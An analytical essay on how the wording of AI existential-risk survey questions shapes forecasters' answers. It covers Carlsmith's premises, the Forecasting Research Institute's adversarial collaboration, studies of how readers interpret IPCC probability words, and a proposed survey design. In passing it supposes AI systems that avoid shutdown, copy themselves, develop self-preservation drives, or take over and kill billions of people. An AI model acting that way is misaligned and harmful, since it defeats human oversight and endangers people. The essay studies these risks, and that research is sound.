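| Disempowerment | 57% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 90% | 40% |
| Overall | 2.8% | 1% |

The two groups gave almost the same answer on Alignment Difficulty, the premise that includes the phrases "much harder" and "superficially attractive". The superforecasters were more confident than the reviewers that APS systems will be feasible and that people will want to build them, but much less worried about what happens after that.

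A stricter reading of "high-impact" doesn't explain this pattern, because it should have raised the answer for Disempowerment. A strict reading of "disempowering" should likewise have raised the answer for Catastrophe, but the superforecasters' median was only 40%. Carlsmith thought Catastrophe was largely a question of philosophy or ethics, and was less inclined to defer to forecasters about it.

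The superforecasters' median answers to the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate. Medians can produce such a gap even if everyone multiplies correctly, so it is not necessarily an effect of the question format. Suppose three people answer two premises with 20% and 20%, 20% and 90%, and 90% and 20%. Their products are 4%, 18% and 18%, so the median product is 18%. But the median answer to each premise is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives only 4%.

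The 2021 reviewers' medians for the individual premises have the opposite problem. They multiply to almost 10%, but the median overall estimate was 2.8%. Comparing the groups premise by premise therefore makes their overall estimates look much further apart than they were.

### What the same wording can't separate

Asking new people the same questions can show whether a pattern of answers recurs, but not why, because their answers depend on how they read the questions as well as what they expect to happen. The 5% for Disempowerment might come from confidence that humans would recover, or from a strict reading of "permanently". Discussion doesn't solve this, because it may lead people to share a reading, an expectation or both.

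One superforecaster gave two forecasts, each based on a different definition of "strategic awareness". Carlsmith averaged them for the public spreadsheet because they were distorting the median. That makes sense in a summary, but it hides the gap between the two forecasts, which is useful for studying interpretation. If the forecaster's expectations were the same both times, the whole gap came from the definition.

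Carlsmith also corrected some very low numbers. The data he received listed several of another superforecaster's answers as 0.01%, but he thought the written review supported entries such as "No answer", "Less than .5%" and, in one case, "<.5% or 5%". Recording 0.5% as 0.01% makes any product that includes it 50 times smaller, so a clerical error can have a bigger effect than most of the disagreements in the survey.

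The superforecasters also put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 at 40%, half their 80% for APS systems. The two forecasts can be consistent because the terms are defined differently, though Carlsmith wasn't sure the definitions differ enough to justify such a large gap. A reviewer who read "APS system" as AGI could have halved their answer to Timelines without being any more doubtful about AI progress.

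The superforecasters gave a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070. Multiplying that by a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 gives 2.4%, more than twice the 1% they gave for all six premises being true. But the later question allows 130 more years and doesn't require every premise to be true, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the question format.

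### An argument about a defined outcome

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, gave both sides a precise question and plenty of time to argue. In its larger 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters had disagreed strongly about AI, but one participant later complained that their group had barely argued. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the follow-up, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The journal *Risk Analysis* later published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

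The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, recommended by Open Philanthropy staff and others in the effective altruism movement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

They defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counted only if, before 2100, either the world economy fell below $1 trillion a year or the population fell below one million, and then stayed there for at least a million years.

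| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptical | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before discussion | 25% | 0.10% | 250 |
| The same, after discussion | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| More than 60% of humans die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| AI causes at least one of several severe harms in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

Both groups were answering the same detailed question, so different readings are unlikely to explain much of the 167-fold gap that remained. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Many participants who changed their forecasts said the project's arguments weren't the reason. These findings are good evidence that people can disagree enormously about AI even when they agree on what the words mean. But the organisers chose the groups because they disagreed, so we can't assume that substantive disagreement explains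 the same proportion of the gap between Carlsmith's reviewers.

Broadening the outcome brought the groups much closer together. The harms in the last row include major population declines and very low self-reported well-being as well as extinction. But that question also replaced the 2100 deadline with a period of 1,000 years, so the change can't be attributed to the longer list of harms alone. The question about 60% of humans dying kept the 2100 deadline. On that question, the ratio fell to 32, although the gap grew from about 20 to 31 percentage points.

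The groups agreed more about a different question, which doesn't show that they had misunderstood the original one. Still, the table shows how answers to a loose question could mislead if people had different outcomes in mind. If a concerned participant thought of existential catastrophe by 2100 and a sceptic thought of severe harm within 1,000 years, they would say 20% and 30%, and the sceptic would look more worried.

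One commenter objected to the definition, estimating that it covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from an AI takeover. He saw no particular reason for the economy to collapse after a takeover. AI systems might kill billions of people and keep nearly all resources, but leave the survivors a tiny share that could still support a large population. Humanity would have lost control of its future while the economy grew rapidly, which wouldn't be an existential catastrophe under the study's definition.

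One of the researchers replied that the team had wanted a definition closer to Toby Ord's, which refers to humanity's long-term potential, but couldn't find satisfactory criteria for deciding whether it had been met. Their concerned advisers thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. He also pointed out that the groups still gave probabilities of 32% and 1% when asked about 60% of humans dying.

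If the definition misses three-quarters of the risk equally for both groups, including the rest would raise their estimates to 80% and 0.48%. The ratio would still be 167. It would narrow only if the missing cases made up a larger share of the risk the sceptics expected than of the risk the other group expected.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found several disagreements about the future that more careful definitions wouldn't remove. Both groups gave around a 90% chance that AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, but they disagreed about how long AI would then take to become far more capable than humans, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Concerned participants were more willing to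 trust multi-step theoretical arguments, and pointed out that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones.

The participants also looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI has dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

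### How differently people read "very likely"

Psychologists have measured how much readers disagree about the meaning of words for probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives such words fixed meanings in its reports. For example, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" means more than 90%.

*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, tested whether the public understands these statements as the IPCC intended, using 25 samples covering 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from an IPCC report and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the scientists had meant, as Smithson (2015) describes in *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict*. They generally chose probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

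One sentence said it was "very likely" that heat waves and heavy rain would become more frequent. According to Fordham University, the vast majority of participants took this to mean a probability of around 70%, and few chose a figure above 90%. Putting the number next to the word helped considerably. For the most extreme terms, it doubled the proportion of answers that matched the guidelines, though Smithson notes that it didn't completely remove the tendency to answer closer to 50%.

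A separate table of definitions seems to help less. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reviews this research and reports that giving readers the IPCC's conversion table only slightly reduced the mismatch. Carlsmith's reviewers could likewise have read the definitions in the survey's footnotes and still answered with an everyday meaning in mind.

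People can also disagree about what a term means even when each of them uses it consistently. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example of one reader who always takes "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance and another who always takes it to mean at least 75%. It also discusses studies which found that one person's reading can change with the context, partly because people already have an idea of how common the event is. *Verbal probabilities* reports an experiment with the probability terms used by American intelligence agencies. Participants matched the official meaning of "roughly even chance" almost perfectly but did worse with "likely" and "unlikely".

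These results apply only partly to words like "strong". The IPCC had published the probability range for each of its terms, and every reader knew that probabilities run from 0% to 100%. Carlsmith's reviewers had no official cut-off for "strong" and no agreed way to measure incentives, so they might have disagreed more than the readers of climate reports. But the reviewers had a long report to explain the context, while the participants in the studies of IPCC wording were members of the public reading single sentences.

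The effect on the final number also differs. If one person reads "very likely" as 70% and another as 90%, their interpretations differ by 20 percentage points. Different cut-offs for "strong" affect the estimates only if people think the incentive might fall between them. The climate experiments show that people often disagree about vague words without knowing it, but we can't use them to work out how many percentage points of a reviewer's answer to attribute to this.

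### What recent studies of expert disagreement found

Experts might also misunderstand each other because some ideas are unfamiliar to them. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 responses. He gave everyone the same definition of AGI: AI that is better than the best human scientists at STEM research. He then asked how well they knew various concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

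Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard of it but knew nothing more. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. Those who knew more about it were less likely to think people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23. Even if familiarity caused the difference, it would account for about 5% of the variance in those answers (the square of the correlation).

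Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. His data fit that explanation, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. 51% of respondents agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so many must have accepted much of the idea without knowing its name.

He also gave respondents one of four short texts, three about the dangers of technology and one an ordinary news article for comparison. Their views moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to show that any of the texts had an effect. A short text teaches less than proper study of the subject, and only 87 people continued past that stage. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that explaining a few concepts would lead most of these experts to agree.

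Field describes two clusters of opinion, one that AI is a controllable tool and the other that it is an agent people may be unable to control. People in the two clusters might have different systems in mind when they hear "advanced AI", which would be partly a difference of reading. Or they might picture the same systems but expect them to behave differently. It isn't possible to tell which explanation applies from whether people agree with a statement such as "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives".

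Some of the other statements were loose enough for people on both sides to accept. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the respondents agreed with both. These views are compatible, since someone can think that a 1% risk deserves concern and that a 50% estimate is exaggerated. The 77% is therefore weak evidence of how large the respondents thought the risk was.

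Respondents also had different catastrophes in mind. One said the biggest misconception was that the risk comes from rogue AI and not from slow damage to society, such as growing inequality. The same problem affects "P(doom)", the popular name for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that "doom" can include extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard way to calculate it.

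Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, studied arguments instead of survey answers. They used three language models to extract reasoning from interviews on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, then compared optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones. They sorted the conflicts between arguments into disagreements about current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values, and separated root disagreements from those that would disappear once a root disagreement was resolved.

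In a September 2026 version of the paper, causal claims made up 40.1% of the root disagreements about existential risk, forecasts 25.7%, facts 19.0% and values 11.1%, which leaves about 4% for definitions. On this evidence, experts who disagree about existential risk mostly expect different things to happen.

The method could easily miss differences in meaning, though. The speakers left 39.7% of their definitional premises unstated, so the models had to infer them. The models also looked for incompatible claims about the same proposition. If two speakers talk about "controlling" AI but mean different things, a model might record a causal disagreement or none at all.

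One of the paper's examples has this difficulty. Yann LeCun concludes that catastrophic risks are overstated and can be managed through gradual development. Roman Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety from superintelligent AI. Someone could believe both that the risk is manageable and that permanent safety can't be guaranteed, just as people fly without a guarantee that the plane will never crash. The two men disagree about much else, including whether people could recover from the first big failure, but part of the contrast comes from how much safety each conclusion requires.

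The shares are also based on counts of disagreements, so they don't measure how much each one affected anyone's probability estimate. A single difference in how people define "catastrophe" could change an estimate more than five disputes about causes. Koçak and colleagues applied the same method to debates about AI companions, where definitions came up somewhat more often than they expected, since people disagreed about what counts as a genuine human connection. But the sample was too small to be confident about the difference.

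### A survey that could measure the effect of wording

To measure how much of the reviewers' spread comes from interpretation, someone would have to ask the same people about more than one reading. A survey could do this in five steps:

1. Half of the reviewers give an overall probability before seeing the premises, and the other half give it afterwards. Nobody sees Carlsmith's figures. This would show some of the effect of the answer format.
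2. Everyone answers the six premises in their original wording.
3. They restate each premise without its vague phrase, as in the elimination test, and describe one case that barely counts and one that just fails to count.
4. They give probabilities for several fixed readings of each premise, with the definition in the question itself and not in a footnote.
5. Half of them read other people's restatements, with the probabilities removed. Everyone then answers the original questions and the fixed readings again.

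Someone would have to write the fixed readings, and existing work shows that this is possible even for "disempowerment". In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) turned experts' worries into forecasting questions with explicit thresholds. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will cause any of several kinds of harm, such as freezing assets that affect at least 1% of the population for over a year, or stopping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. These harms would be early warnings, far short of permanent disempowerment, but the same approach could work for larger losses of power.

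The following example uses invented reviewers and numbers. Four people estimate the probability of Disempowerment, assuming the earlier premises are true. The broad reading requires only that AI systems permanently control nearly all resources, even if people live comfortably. The narrow reading also requires that people have no say in how they live. Each person's original answer matches the reading their restatement describes.

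| Reviewer | Broad reading | Narrow reading | Reading they used | Original answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 70% | 40% | Broad | 70% |
| Piotr | 60% | 30% | Narrow | 30% |
| Mei | 50% | 20% | Broad | 50% |
| Sam | 20% | 10% | Narrow | 10% |

The largest original answer is seven times the smallest. That ratio falls to 3.5 if everyone uses the broad reading and to four if everyone uses the narrow one. The variance across all four people's answers, measured on a logarithmic scale, falls by 56% with a shared broad reading and by 50% with a shared narrow reading. So interpretation accounts for roughly half of the spread in answers to this premise, and the rest is substantive disagreement.

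The results depend heavily on the scale. If we measure the same answers in percentage points, the shared broad reading removes only 30% of the variance and the narrow one removes 75%. A logarithmic scale suits answers that people will multiply, but researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

They would also have to check whether the different readings change the totals. Suppose all four people think that 90% of the narrow outcomes would be existential catastrophes and that none of the milder outcomes would be. Nadia's probability of disempowerment followed by catastrophe is then 90% of 40%, or 36%, whichever reading she uses. The others get 27%, 18% and 9%. Interpretation explains about half of the spread in Disempowerment but none of the spread in the totals, because the answers for Catastrophe offset its effect.

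The final step would show whether people change their reading or their expectations. If Piotr reads Nadia's restatement and raises his original answer from 30% to 60%, but still gives 60% and 30% for the two fixed readings, he has probably adopted her reading. If his fixed answers rise as well, her restatement may have alerted him to a danger he had overlooked. The group that sees no restatements is needed because some people would change their answers simply from thinking about the questions again.

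Some respondents will also make mistakes. In the climate study, each person's best estimate should normally have fallen between their lowest and highest. When Smithson reanalysed the 10,792 responses, he removed the fifth or so that broke this rule, which left 8,665. The new survey could include a similarly simple check, because a narrow reading can't be more probable than a broad reading that contains it.

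Asking about every combination of readings would be impractical, because three readings for each of six premises give 3⁶, or 729, ways to interpret the whole argument, and each later probability depends on the earlier readings. A study could instead use one strict and one loose set of definitions, which needs only 12 answers per reviewer, and then test a few phrases separately. Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment would be good premises to start with, because they accounted for the largest shares of the original spread.

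Even this would take a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues, who interviewed 24 people and wrote 75 questions, describe the process as labour-intensive. The survey would also need many more than 12 reviewers, so that no single person could change the results much. Asking the original reviewers again would still be worthwhile, but after five years they might not remember what they meant, and their new answers would reflect what they have learned about AI since.
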